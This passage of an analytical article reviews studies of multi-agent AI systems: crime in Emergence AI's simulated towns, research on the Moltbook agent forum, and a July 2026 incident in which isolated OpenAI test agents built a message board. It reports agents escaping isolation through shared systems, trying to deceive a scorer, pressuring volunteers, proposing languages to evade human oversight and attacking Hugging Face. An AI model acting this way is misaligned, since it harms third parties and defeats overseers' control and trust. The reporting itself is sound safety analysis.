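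A simpler explanation is that Grok played different roles in the two towns. In the Grok town it played all ten characters, but in the mixed town it played only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. Gemini played Anchor, the character instructed to create conflict. In the later version of the town by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, Anchor committed 86% to 90% of the crimes in two studies. Excluding such an agent would by itself reduce the average crime rate per agent by a factor of roughly six to nine.

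Roles can't fully explain the crimes. In the Grok town, five agents committed crimes on the first day, and Kade's crime rate there was 3.6%. In the mixed town, the Gemini-run Anchor committed only three crimes. But one character may affect how often the others fight. The paper lists five violent acts or thefts from the first 90 minutes of the Grok town, and Anchor was the attacker or the victim in every one.

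Comparing the same three characters in both towns would remove much of this uncertainty, and the published logs should make that possible. Running the mixed town several times with the models assigned to different roles would also help. If Grok agents became more peaceful in every role, that would be much stronger evidence that living among other models caused the change.

Akkil has offered a more direct account of how such an effect might work, saying in Shaastra that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. But hugs could also cluster because agents are at the same social event, or because the prompt tells every agent to use hugs to express strong feelings. An experiment to test whether hugs spread would need to compare agents that received a hug with similar agents that didn't.

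### An attempt to rebuild the town

Emergence AI did not release the program that ran its towns. Hyland-Wood and colleagues asked for it without success, then wrote their own version and reported 79 runs. They used ten agents running Grok 4.20, because xAI had retired the older version of Grok. The agents had 39 tools. The runs lasted only two or three simulated days, so they made the time-based rules five times faster.

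This study does not independently confirm that Grok agents become violent, because the researchers wanted a violent town in which to test ways of controlling crime, including a system for verifying agents' actions that they had helped design. In the first trial runs, every agent died for lack of energy, so the researchers added paid work. Later they made crime more rewarding until there were at least ten crimes per simulated day. They registered their plans in advance and reported every run, but they still had an interest in the outcome.

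The repeated runs still show that the original study's one run per condition is too few to estimate violence or survival. In three runs with the same rules and no enforcement, the agents committed 33, 4 and 0 crimes. Seven agents survived the run with 33 crimes, while only two or three survived each of the others. In another three runs, the researchers blocked every crime, but one town still lost seven agents to exhaustion. Less violence therefore does not always mean more survivors.

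Emergence AI ran each of its original configurations several times, and Akkil and colleagues report that the broad outcomes were consistent. But they published figures from only one representative run of each and did not say how much the figures varied between runs, so readers can't tell whether the fall from 4.6% to 0.4% is large compared with that variation.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tested whether punishment changes behaviour. When agents could report crimes from anywhere, convicted offenders lost some of their influence in the town. Punished agents usually committed another crime within about an hour of simulated time. Anchor received 54 of the 57 punishments and treated them as more of the conflict it was supposed to create. For Anchor, at least, instructions seem to have mattered more than punishment.

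The last of their studies comes closest to testing whether agents behave worse when those around them behave badly. They divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which ran the system for blocking and judging crimes. In one version, that organisation secretly let its own agents commit crimes and rejected every complaint against them. One of its agents, Anchor, committed 71 crimes, including 32 against agents from the other two organisations.

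Those agents didn't become more aggressive in response. They attempted five crimes against the cheating organisation's agents, compared with six when the system was honest, and they never proposed removing an offender. This seems to be evidence against a quick drift towards crime. But they had read in their prompt that any attempted crime would be blocked, so they may have seen no point in trying. Two simulated days may also be too short for norms to change.

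### Early warnings

Akkil and colleagues observed that the five towns began to diverge within the first week, and suggest that early data could predict how a society will turn out. The company's announcement also claims that agent societies reach tipping points where they either coordinate fully or suddenly collapse, so people who wait for signs of trouble may intervene too late.

They did not test either idea by forecasting new runs. With only five towns, each running on a different model or mixture, almost any first-day difference will appear to predict the outcome, even which company made the model. A proper test would involve fixing a forecasting rule, starting perhaps 20 new towns, making predictions after three days and comparing them with what happened. Even then, the formal limits on prediction discussed earlier could make some outcomes impossible to forecast from their starting conditions.

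The existing results also suggest that the choice of warning sign would matter. High early crime preceded extinction in the Grok town but not in the Gemini town, and almost no crime preceded extinction in the GPT-5-mini town. In the Claude town, the classifier flagged no deception until the tenth day. Monitoring that stopped after a week would have found no problems there, which is one of the better arguments for long runs.

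Time is less important for explaining the violence, because agents in the Grok town were punching one another within hours. This counts against the researchers' explanation, reported in September 2026 in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, that the models were inclined to commit crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The headline's reference to survival is also doubtful, because only 24 of the 237 crimes counted in the mixed town were thefts, and punches and fires don't restore energy.

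The tipping-point claim has a similar problem in the mixed town, where crime rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. The company's announcement links the levelling-off to the deaths of seven agents, which would reduce crime even if the survivors behaved as before.

### What a simulated town can show about real agents

The best argument for studying these towns is that companies will soon use agents from different makers in the same systems. Prasenjit Dey, who leads Emergence AI's operations in India, told Shaastra that some of those agents may have had less testing than others, and asked how a company could ensure that one agent wouldn't collude with another after noticing a weakness in it. Testing agents one at a time can't show whether they would collude. Emergence AI also has a commercial reason to stress such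 risks, since it builds AI agents for businesses and argues that they need formally verified safety systems.

Researchers outside the company draw more limited conclusions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues treat the crimes in their own town as moves in a game rather than a failure of the model, and they write that their results provide little evidence about harm in the real world. But they think that in the real world, too, an agent's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions, which the other parties dealing with it do not control.

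Adam Binksmith, a co-founder of the organisation that runs the AI Village, also sees value in observing agents for long periods as people give them more freedom. But he compares the Village to an ecosystem that an anthropologist might study, rather than presenting it as a controlled experiment. Emergence World is more controlled because all its towns share the same roles and rules. However, it has only one published run of each town, so it is still more useful for finding cases worth investigating than for measuring how often they occur.

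A separate question is whether simulated societies can predict what people would do. James He, whose company Artificial Societies simulates groups of people for business clients, points out that language models learn from the internet, where people interact differently than they do in person. His company tries to reproduce trends in whole groups instead of relying on conversations between individual agents. That may help when real data on those trends exist. But as the comparison by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues showed, a model that matches a group's average can still be wrong about how the group's members would respond to a new policy.

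The designers' influence is the larger problem for predicting how agents will behave at work. A company can prevent arson in a simulated town by removing the arson tool. Business agents rarely have a tool labelled as a crime, but they may well have permission to delete shared files or spend money, and misuse of those permissions could look like ordinary work. A more realistic town would include such permissions, describe them neutrally and give agents legitimate reasons to use them. The false appeals for credits are closer to this risk than the punches are, because the agents made them in ordinary messages and no tool description suggested them.

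The choice of models also limits the results. Emergence AI chose relatively cheap ones because thousands of turns per agent are expensive, and the Grok version did not reason before it acted. The company has announced a second season with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT-5.4, which could show whether stronger models recharge when they need to. To show whether an agent's neighbours change its behaviour, the company would also need to rotate the models among the roles and publish more than one run of each town.

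## Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents, on 28 January 2026. Thousands of owners each configure their own agent, so no single designer chooses the characters, as one does in a simulated town. Within days of the launch, screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion and denouncing humanity spread around the world. Researchers have since tried to find out how much of this came from the agents, and whether the agents affected one another at all.

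### How an agent takes part

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that the owner configures the agent through several text files and can add a memory file. These files stay on that computer, so researchers studying the forum can't see what an owner told an agent to do.

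*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. The agent installs a file of instructions from the site and follows them to add the forum to its "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent to work through a checklist. At each check, the agent downloads the current checklist from Moltbook's server, reads the feed, may comment or post, and then goes idle. Checks were about four hours apart at first, then 30 minutes apart from 5 February. Agents can also vote on posts and create topic forums called submolts. Humans can read everything but are not supposed to post.

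Owners still decide how freely their agents act. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces several sets of rules for agents on Moltbook. One includes the instruction "Act on your own judgment. Do not wait for human input." Under another, the agent may not keep any memory between sessions. An agent with the first set of rules may post without anyone prompting it, but it does so because its owner wanted it to.

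### Growth, verification and sale

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* reports that 19 agents were active in comment threads on launch day, 3,254 two days later and 23,262 on 4 February. By 8 February the number had fallen to 8,420. About 2.6 million agents had registered by mid-February, but only 38,830 accounts had written a post by 8 February. Registering took a single automated request, so one person could create thousands of accounts with a short script. The security company Wiz found that 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each. In June, the site listed 2.9 million registered agents, and human owners had verified 206,839 of them.

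Most of the active accounts soon went quiet. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of the 53,809 accounts that had posted or commented at least five times did nothing in the last two days of a 40-day period. An agent that visits once a week could count as gone by this measure, but the largest group had last appeared around 1 and 2 February, more than a month earlier.

At first, Moltbook could not check whether an agent had written a post. Wiz found its database exposed, which let anyone post as any agent, and Moltbook took the site offline to fix the problem. Reece Rogers, a journalist at *Wired*, got onto the site by copying the commands that agents use. In February, Moltbook added a lobster-themed maths puzzle in garbled text, which a language model can solve faster than a person. But a person can have a model solve the puzzle and then post whatever they like, so a correct answer suggests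 that a model was involved, but not that it chose what to post.

Moltbook added the puzzles to its instructions on 25 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that over the next week, daily posts rose from about 12,000 to 32,000 and the share flagged as spam rose from 8% to 16%. Moltbook relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzles may not have caused either change, but they did not stop spam.

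Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum and announced that Moltbook's team would join Meta Superintelligence Labs. The forum is still active, but most of the detailed research covers the six weeks before the sale.

### What the agents posted

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from Moltbook's first nine days, when the forum had 27,269 agents. It reports that the agents spontaneously developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. It measured this by keyword search, which found 99,952 mentions of governance, 99,379 of economic topics and 19,988 of religion.

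Keywords can't distinguish an economy from spam about money. For example, one operation posted the same command to create units of a digital token 2,411 times under 136 agent names. The best-known religion, Crustafarianism, had five tenets, a lobster god and a theology that compared consciousness to moulting, but its forum, or submolt, had only 153 posts, about 0.1% of the total, and 51 subscribers.

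Token spam later filled much of the forum. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,335 agents for the first month and found that commands in a single token format made up 57% of all posts. About 356,000 of these posts appeared on 9 February alone. Studies that include them describe a very different forum from studies that remove them. The socialization study removed any post repeated more than 1,000 times.

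A submolt's name is a poor guide to its content. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts into 13 topics and found that 92.5% of the larger submolts contained nearly all the topics in similar proportions. The travel submolt had no posts about travel. Zerhoudi and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, which found that agents organised themselves into thematic communities. Both findings could be right if agents create forums on particular themes and then post anything in them.

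Estimates of hostility depend heavily on the method. Zhang and colleagues counted 74,138 mentions of conflict by keyword. Feng and colleagues used a language model to judge each comment and found hostility in 3.6% of comments under non-hostile posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier trained on human debates, which labelled only 0.01% of replies as disagreement. A keyword search counts an agent writing about war as conflict, and the classifier may miss polite objections, so neither result is a good estimate of how often agents quarrelled.

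Openly anti-human posts were rare. Zhang and colleagues found 646, compared with 13,644 pro-human ones. Manik and Wang found few toxic replies, although about 18% of the posts they studied contained language that encouraged some action. Riegler and Gautam still rated the platform's risk as critical, citing manipulation, coordinated bot networks and anti-human sentiment.

Zhang and colleagues report that posts containing attacks, such as attempts to talk agents out of their safety rules, scored six times as high as normal posts. Fake votes probably account for much of this difference, so the high scores are poor evidence that agents found the attacks persuasive. Four posts with between 586,000 and 731,000 points each supply more than half of the attack posts' total score. Three of these came from accounts that flooded the forum with comments on 5 February. Another post from the same period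 included working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system. In the larger dataset that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, no post has more than 7,858 upvotes.

### Why few replies are returned

Reciprocity is the share of links between agents that are returned. If agent A comments on something by agent B, researchers draw a link from A to B. The link is reciprocated if B also comments on something by A, then or later. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 37,710 of 1,151,825 links (3.3%) were reciprocated.

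| Study | Period in 2026 | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January to 5 February | 4.1% |
| *The Moltbook Illusion* | 27 January to 5 February | 1.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 3.3% |

These figures may not be exactly comparable, because some researchers count links and others may count pairs. If 100 pairs of agents are connected and four of the connections are mutual, reciprocity is 4% by pairs. But those pairs have 104 links, eight of which are reciprocated, so reciprocity is 7.7% by links.

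By either measure, reciprocity is much lower than among people. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite figures of 30% to 60% for online communities and 22% for Twitter, though the Twitter figure counts mutual follows, and following someone takes less effort than commenting.

*The Moltbook Illusion* reports 68,207 links among 22,620 agents. About 1% of the links were reciprocated, roughly 80 times the 0.013% expected if the links had pointed to agents at random. Very active accounts are more likely to meet twice by accident, which explains some of the difference, but agents may also have returned some comments because they had met before.

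The forum's design also limits reciprocity. In the same network, 86% of first contacts were comments on new posts with fewer than ten upvotes. An agent that comments on a few of the latest posts by strangers when it runs is unlikely to meet the same agents again. Moltbook could test this by showing some agents more posts from accounts they had already talked to.

Conversations were also short. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91% of authors never commented under their own posts, and that in 86% of threads with comments, no comment got a reply. The first comment typically arrived within a minute, which they take as a sign that agents were not really reading. This is weak evidence, because a language model can read a post and write a reply in seconds. Stronger evidence is that comments often had no apparent connection to the post, although this result comes from the same classifier that found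 almost no disagreement.

Influence is possible even when reciprocity is low, since an agent could copy ideas from a post without hearing from its author. Frequent replies don't prove influence either, because two agents could exchange stock phrases for weeks without changing each other's behaviour. To detect influence, researchers have to compare what an agent writes before and after contact.

### Whether contact changed what agents wrote later

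*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* made this comparison. The researchers used a program that converts each post into a list of numbers, with similar lists for posts that have similar meanings. They then ran two main tests.

The first was whether agents learned from votes. The researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three highest-scoring and the three lowest-scoring. They checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer to the popular ones. Because an agent's topics may drift for other reasons, they repeated the calculation with the scores shuffled at random. Real and shuffled scores gave almost the same result, so votes had no visible effect.

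The second question was whether agents were influenced by posts they had commented on. The researchers compared an agent's 20 posts before the comment with its 20 posts after, to see whether the later ones were more similar to the post it had commented on. As a baseline, they did the same with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on, and again found almost no difference between the commented-on posts and the baseline.

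The way these agents work could explain both results. At each check, an agent's context includes its checklist and its owner's instructions, but nothing from posts it read earlier except what it saved to memory.

The second test included only agents with about 40 posts or more, while the average in the MoltNet data was seven posts in a month. The test therefore covers unusually busy accounts, many of which may have been running scripts. An average near zero could also hide a few agents that others did influence.

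Feng and colleagues conclude instead that agents "respond strongly to social rewards". For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. If upvotes had no effect, this share would be slightly below half on average. It was about 60% for the agents with the most karma (the forum's running total of votes) and about 35% for those with little. But an agent that keeps posting has more chances to collect karma, so the difference could exist even if votes had no effect on posting.

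They also found that 71% of agents wrote posts less similar to their profile descriptions after their most popular post. They did not compare this with shuffled votes, and agents in their data drifted away from their descriptions during their first week anyway. New agents often begin by introducing themselves, and introductions tend to resemble profiles. The socialization study's shuffled baseline accounts for this kind of drift, so its negative result is more convincing.

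MoltNet has better evidence that agents reacted to what they had just read. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the token spam in submolts devoted to other subjects, 305 of which complained about it. One agent wrote that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs", referring to the format of the commands. An agent that had never seen the feed would have no reason to write this. Hostility also seemed to spread within threads. When the first comment was hostile, 26% of later ones were too, compared with 11% otherwise. But the post itself could have provoked each commenter separately, so an isolated baseline would need to show agents the same post without any comments.

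Agents therefore seem to have responded to one another in the moment without changing much afterwards. By the definition used here, a complaint about spam could count as minor emergent behaviour, but showing that agents had formed a lasting norm against spam would require better evidence.

### One checklist for everyone

Agents can also act alike because they all download the same instructions. Moltbook's instructions suggested that an agent "share something you helped your human with today", and before the site went offline, about 17% of posts contained phrases such as "my human". In every version of the instructions that Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered, the code examples posted only to the submolt called "general". That submolt received 63% of all posts, although a large share of those were token spam.

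Zerhoudi and colleagues also compared the forum before and after changes to the instructions:

| Date | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Checks every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts with any comments fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on an account's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new account fell from 33 to 4 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in "general" | Daily cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
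| About 1 March | New checklist | Daily posts fell by 48% |

They conclude that agents obey firm limits and checklist steps but ignore general advice, such as advice to upvote good posts. That is plausible, but some of the comparisons are weak. Cryptocurrency's share of posts in "general" fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so total posting there must have dropped by about 80%, and cryptocurrency posts would have fallen by nearly as much without the ban. New accounts were supposed to be limited to three posts on their first day, yet they averaged 3.57 after the limit took effect, so Moltbook can't have enforced it consistently.

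An experiment that gave random groups of agents different checklists could measure the effect properly. Meta could run one on the forum, but outside researchers can't.

### Telling humans from agents by their timing

*The Moltbook Illusion* uses the timing of posts to try to separate autonomous agents from those that people were prompting. It assumes that an agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while people prompt their agents at irregular times. For each account, the paper calculates the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap.

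If an agent posts exactly every four hours, the coefficient of variation is 0. If its gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average gap is still four hours but the coefficient is 1.3. The paper treats values below 0.5 as autonomous, values above 1 as human-influenced, and anything in between as unclear.

The 12 February version of *The Moltbook Illusion* classified 15.3% of accounts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear, counting only the 9,838 of 55,932 accounts with at least five posts. A version from five days earlier put the autonomous share at 26.5% and the human-influenced share at 36.8%. The later version covers more days and requires more posts per account. A measure of who controls an account should not change this much with the period covered or the minimum number of posts.

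There are several ways for an autonomous agent to look irregular:

- **Skipped posts.** An agent doesn't have to post at every check. If it posts with probability p each time, independently, its coefficient is √(1 − p). It counts as autonomous only if it posts at more than 75% of its checks. An agent that posts at one check in ten has a coefficient of 0.95, just short of human-influenced.
- **The shutdown.** Moltbook went offline for what the paper describes as 44 hours. An agent that posted every four hours for five days, apart from one 44-hour gap, would have a coefficient of about 1.3 and count as human-influenced.
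- **The new schedule.** An agent that posted every four hours for five days and then every 30 minutes for another five, as the instructions changed, would score about 1.2.
- **Unreliable machines.** OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer, and a laptop that sleeps overnight leaves a gap. Shapira and colleagues had also found their agents' scheduled check-ins to be buggy.

Regular timing isn't good evidence of autonomy either. The accounts that the paper calls autonomous typically posted 11 times a day, but an agent that checked every four hours and posted once each time would post only six times. Some of the accounts may have been simple scripts that posted on a timer, perhaps without a language model.

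In a partial test, Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of their study. Of these, 99 had irregular timing, but they often acted several times a minute, and one had a typical gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too short for a person typing. This shows that software can be highly irregular, but it doesn't directly contradict the paper's classifications, because the researchers counted comments as well as posts and used a threshold of 0.7.

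### A shutdown that proves less than it seems

*The Moltbook Illusion* says that its timing evidence needs independent support. In the first version, accounts with irregular timing posted more promotional content and more often had owners with no Twitter followers. In the second version, which had more data, neither content nor ownership was significantly related to timing, and the paper relies mainly on the shutdown for support.

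When the forum reopened, every agent's owner had to set up a new access key. The paper reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But any account that had posted before the shutdown had a long gap in its record, which made it look irregular whoever controlled it. The 36.9% is also close to the overall share in the paper's first version, while the second version puts that share at 54.8%.

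The same paper reports elsewhere that 47.9% of accounts were regular in the days after the restart, which it attributes to scheduled agents resuming before their owners did. This contradicts its other account of who came back first, yet the paper treats both as support for its method.

The length of the shutdown is uncertain. The paper's start and end times, the evening of 31 January and the afternoon of 3 February, are 68 hours apart rather than the reported 44. The socialization study counted 19,753 active agents on 2 February, when the forum was supposedly closed. The outage was probably shorter than the paper's dates suggest, which makes it hard to know which accounts were returning and when.

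The 54.8% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many accounts people were controlling, and no reliable estimate exists. To get one, researchers could run their own agents on the forum, prompt some of them by hand at known times, and check whether the method can distinguish those agents from the rest.

### Other signs of human control

There is better evidence of human involvement that doesn't depend on this method. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. A cryptocurrency called MOLT, launched alongside the forum, rose by more than 1,800% in a day, so some people stood to profit from the attention.

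Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during working hours in North America and Europe, and inferred that people ran most agents interactively. The daily pattern suggests that owners influenced when their agents were active, but agents running on their own would show the same pattern if their owners switched off their computers at night.

Some people clearly ran many accounts at once. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all on that day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. The first version of *The Moltbook Illusion* attributes all four accounts to one person, but the later version adds that their comments were unusually varied and might have come from several operators. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate posts, in 13.7% of all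 agents.

Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that there were no bot farms because almost every Twitter account linked to an agent was linked to only one agent, but a person can open many Twitter accounts. The typical owner's account had no followers, and 71% had neither a profile picture nor a description. Someone who opened a new account for each agent would likely leave the accounts this empty, though many ordinary owners may also have opened one just to join Moltbook.

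### Where the viral themes began

*The Moltbook Illusion* also traced six themes that had attracted attention. For each, it searched for keywords, found the earliest post that contained one and checked its author's timing. It then compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of first author | Fall in share of posts | Paper's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5 times | Human |
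| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9 times | Human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5 times | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2 times | Human |
| "My human" | Too few posts | 3.9 times | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret languages | Too few posts | 1.6 times | Mixed |

No theme began with an account that the method classed as autonomous. But only four themes had a first account that could be classified, and only 15.3% of all classifiable accounts were classed as autonomous. Four accounts drawn at random from the classifiable ones would include no autonomous accounts about 51% of the time. The result is consistent with human authorship but adds little evidence for it.

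The other arguments are also weak. The first post with a keyword such as "existence" or "awareness" may not have inspired the later ones. All six themes became less common after the shutdown, including the one Moltbook itself suggested, which could happen if many new posts were about other subjects. The paper also argues that the first post on consciousness, which compared error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, was too sophisticated for an untrained system, but a language model can easily write such a post. Copies of Claude talking only to each other also turn to consciousness, so an agent could have raised the subject without a person suggesting it.

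People faked or staged some of the best-known viral stories, and nobody has shown that any of the six themes arose from interaction between autonomous agents. But for most posts, it is unknown how independently the author acted. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the paper's broader claim that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. In a single paper, Zhang and colleagues call Moltbook an "emergent society" based on the words in its posts, and describe an "illusion of sociality" based on who replied to whom. Both findings can hold because agents can write about community without forming one. In their data, the quarter of agents that used the most language about identity and consciousness interacted with 38% fewer other agents than the quarter just below them.

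Studies of overall patterns can make the forum look more human. In the largest study of the forum so far, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026, revised October) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. As on human forums, a few accounts and posts received most of the attention, and interest in a post faded over time. Unlike on human forums, upvotes rose less than proportionally with the size of the discussion.

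These patterns don't show that agents influence one another's ideas. A feed that gives popular posts more exposure can concentrate attention on a few of them even if each agent picks at random from what it sees. Itkin found the same problem with EconAgent, where coin tosses reproduced a well-known economic law. A simulation of Moltbook's feed with random commenters would show which patterns appear without language models.

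In October, Beltoft and colleagues published an analysis of more than 500 posts that proposed new languages for agents, some meant to save tokens and others to evade human oversight. These proposals alone don't establish that agents used the languages. To show that one had spread, researchers would need to find other agents using it later, in posts that the agents' owners had not asked for.

Since Meta bought the forum, no published study has repeated the tests of whether its agents influence one another. Newer models with better memory might carry more from one visit to the next, so the finding that agents barely changed one another may apply only to the agents of early 2026. Meta is in the best position to find out, because it controls the feed and can see which posts each agent reads. It could show half of a group of agents the live forum and the other half old posts by agents they had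 never interacted with, then compare what the two halves wrote a month later.

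## The July 2026 incident in which isolated OpenAI agents organised themselves

Agents on Moltbook could talk to one another, but they seem to have changed one another very little. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart created their own place to talk, and within three days hundreds of them were attacking another company together.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string of text, called a flag, as proof. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment. About 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents got round their isolation by exploiting weaknesses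 in systems they shared, and they tried to deceive the program they expected to score their work.

These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

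### From a request for help to shared projects

Agents began leaving messages two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in a software service that many agents used: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents started leaving similar notes the next day. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security alert on 27 June also led staff to the message board, and that they decided they did not need to stop the test.

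By 4 July, the agents were so active that the service crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had discovered the messages and shut the operation down, but OpenAI later described the erasure as a side effect of the repair. The managers handling the response did not yet know how much the agents had been communicating.

After testing resumed, agents started two new boards about five hours apart. The agent that started the second did not know about the first. It had concluded that its task was impossible, and it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages on this board, which became the main one.

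On the first evening, most messages were questions and requests. Agents that happened to have the same task formed small teams. By 10 July, most messages concerned larger projects to make the scorer accept answers to impossible tasks. The change makes sense because a solution to one task helps only the agents with that task, whereas a general way to cheat would help every agent on the board.

The projects were based on a mistake. Agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version checked only whether the flag was correct, so most of the agents, who already had the correct flag, could have submitted it and passed. An agent stops running once it submits, so none of them could easily discover the mistake, and agents already on the board passed the belief on to newcomers. Something similar happened in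 the AI Village, where a polite rejection became an endorsement as agents copied it from one memory file to the next.

Even so, the group did some things that its members could not have done alone. On the board, some agents arranged for the others to receive information about the scoring after their own runs had ended. This passes the isolated-baseline test almost by definition, because a lone agent can never observe what happens after it submits. Wijk and colleagues are less sure how useful the collaboration was overall, since by 13 July the agents had not found the general cheat they were looking for.

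### One coordinator among many

About ten hours after the main board started, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The newcomer then became the board's most important early coordinator, a role that a developer would assign in a planned team of agents but that nobody had given it. It reasoned that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and sent out hundreds of assignments.

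While it was active, this agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from around 20% at first to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. These figures understate its reach, because agents that received work often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work passed down from it at some point. Because the sample was small, the share among all agents could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

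The coordinator could not force the other agents to obey. Agents other than the coordinator led the attack on Hugging Face, including the first one to run its own code on the company's servers.

### Signals, mailboxes and signatures

Agents managed shared resources with a small set of signals. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to tell them to proceed and VETO to block a plan. A resource could also have an "owner", the only agent supposed to change it.

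These signals sometimes worked well. In one team, a file that everyone needed disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. But in another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, too little time for anyone to respond, and then went ahead.

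The board also shows how a convention can spread when, unlike the letters in the naming game, it has a practical use. By the evening of 9 July, the main list of messages had become unwieldy, and an agent created a personal mailbox where others could write to it, but nobody did. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and waited another five hours for its first message from a peer. Then a third agent made a mailbox, and a fourth looked at it and copied it. By the end of 13 July, about 19,500 messages had used mailboxes. The first two mailboxes could be another case of copies of one model having the same idea.

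Digital signatures spread faster. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name, which had triggered an unwanted action. Within a few hours, 19 agents had set up signatures to prove who they were, and they signed 429 messages that day. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature, so signing did not always guard against impersonation.

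### Recruiters and volunteers

Some of the experiments were likely to ruin the task of any agent that ran them, so the coordinator assigned long-running agents to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. Some of the volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

The recruiters could be insistent. One volunteer received approval on condition that it "accept permadeath". Another promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A peer urged it to keep its word, arguing that the result would help hundreds of agents and that the volunteer had already lost its own chance of passing. The volunteer, which had earlier reasoned that "We should obey collective", apparently gave in.

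This seems to differ sharply from the simulated public goods games, in which large groups became mostly selfish. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents free-riding. One reason may be that volunteers had little to lose, since many believed they had already disqualified themselves. If an agent thinks it has a 1% chance of passing, it gives up 0.01 passes on average by volunteering. If its experiment raises the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each, the group gains 0.3 passes on average. There was also no process here that rewarded selfishness, whereas users in the simulation copied whichever strategy had earned the most.

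A completely selfish agent would still have had no reason to volunteer, so some of these agents gave weight to the success of others, though within limits. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment prepared a more ambitious version for itself, then removed it minutes before submitting because the risk to its own task seemed too high.

### Quarrels over what they had to share

The clearest conflicts on the board were over files, queues and servers, which are harder to share than information because an agent can give information away and still have it. One agent found that somebody had changed its files despite a HOLD, suspected the culprit was "reckless or malign", and set out to change them back. Another complained that a peer was flooding a shared channel and blocking its work, and had ignored requests to pause.

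Agents also disagreed about what was acceptable. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get round security), and the first agent dropped it. Both were using systems that the agents had broken into, and the one that objected was probably taking part in the attack.

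### The attack on Hugging Face

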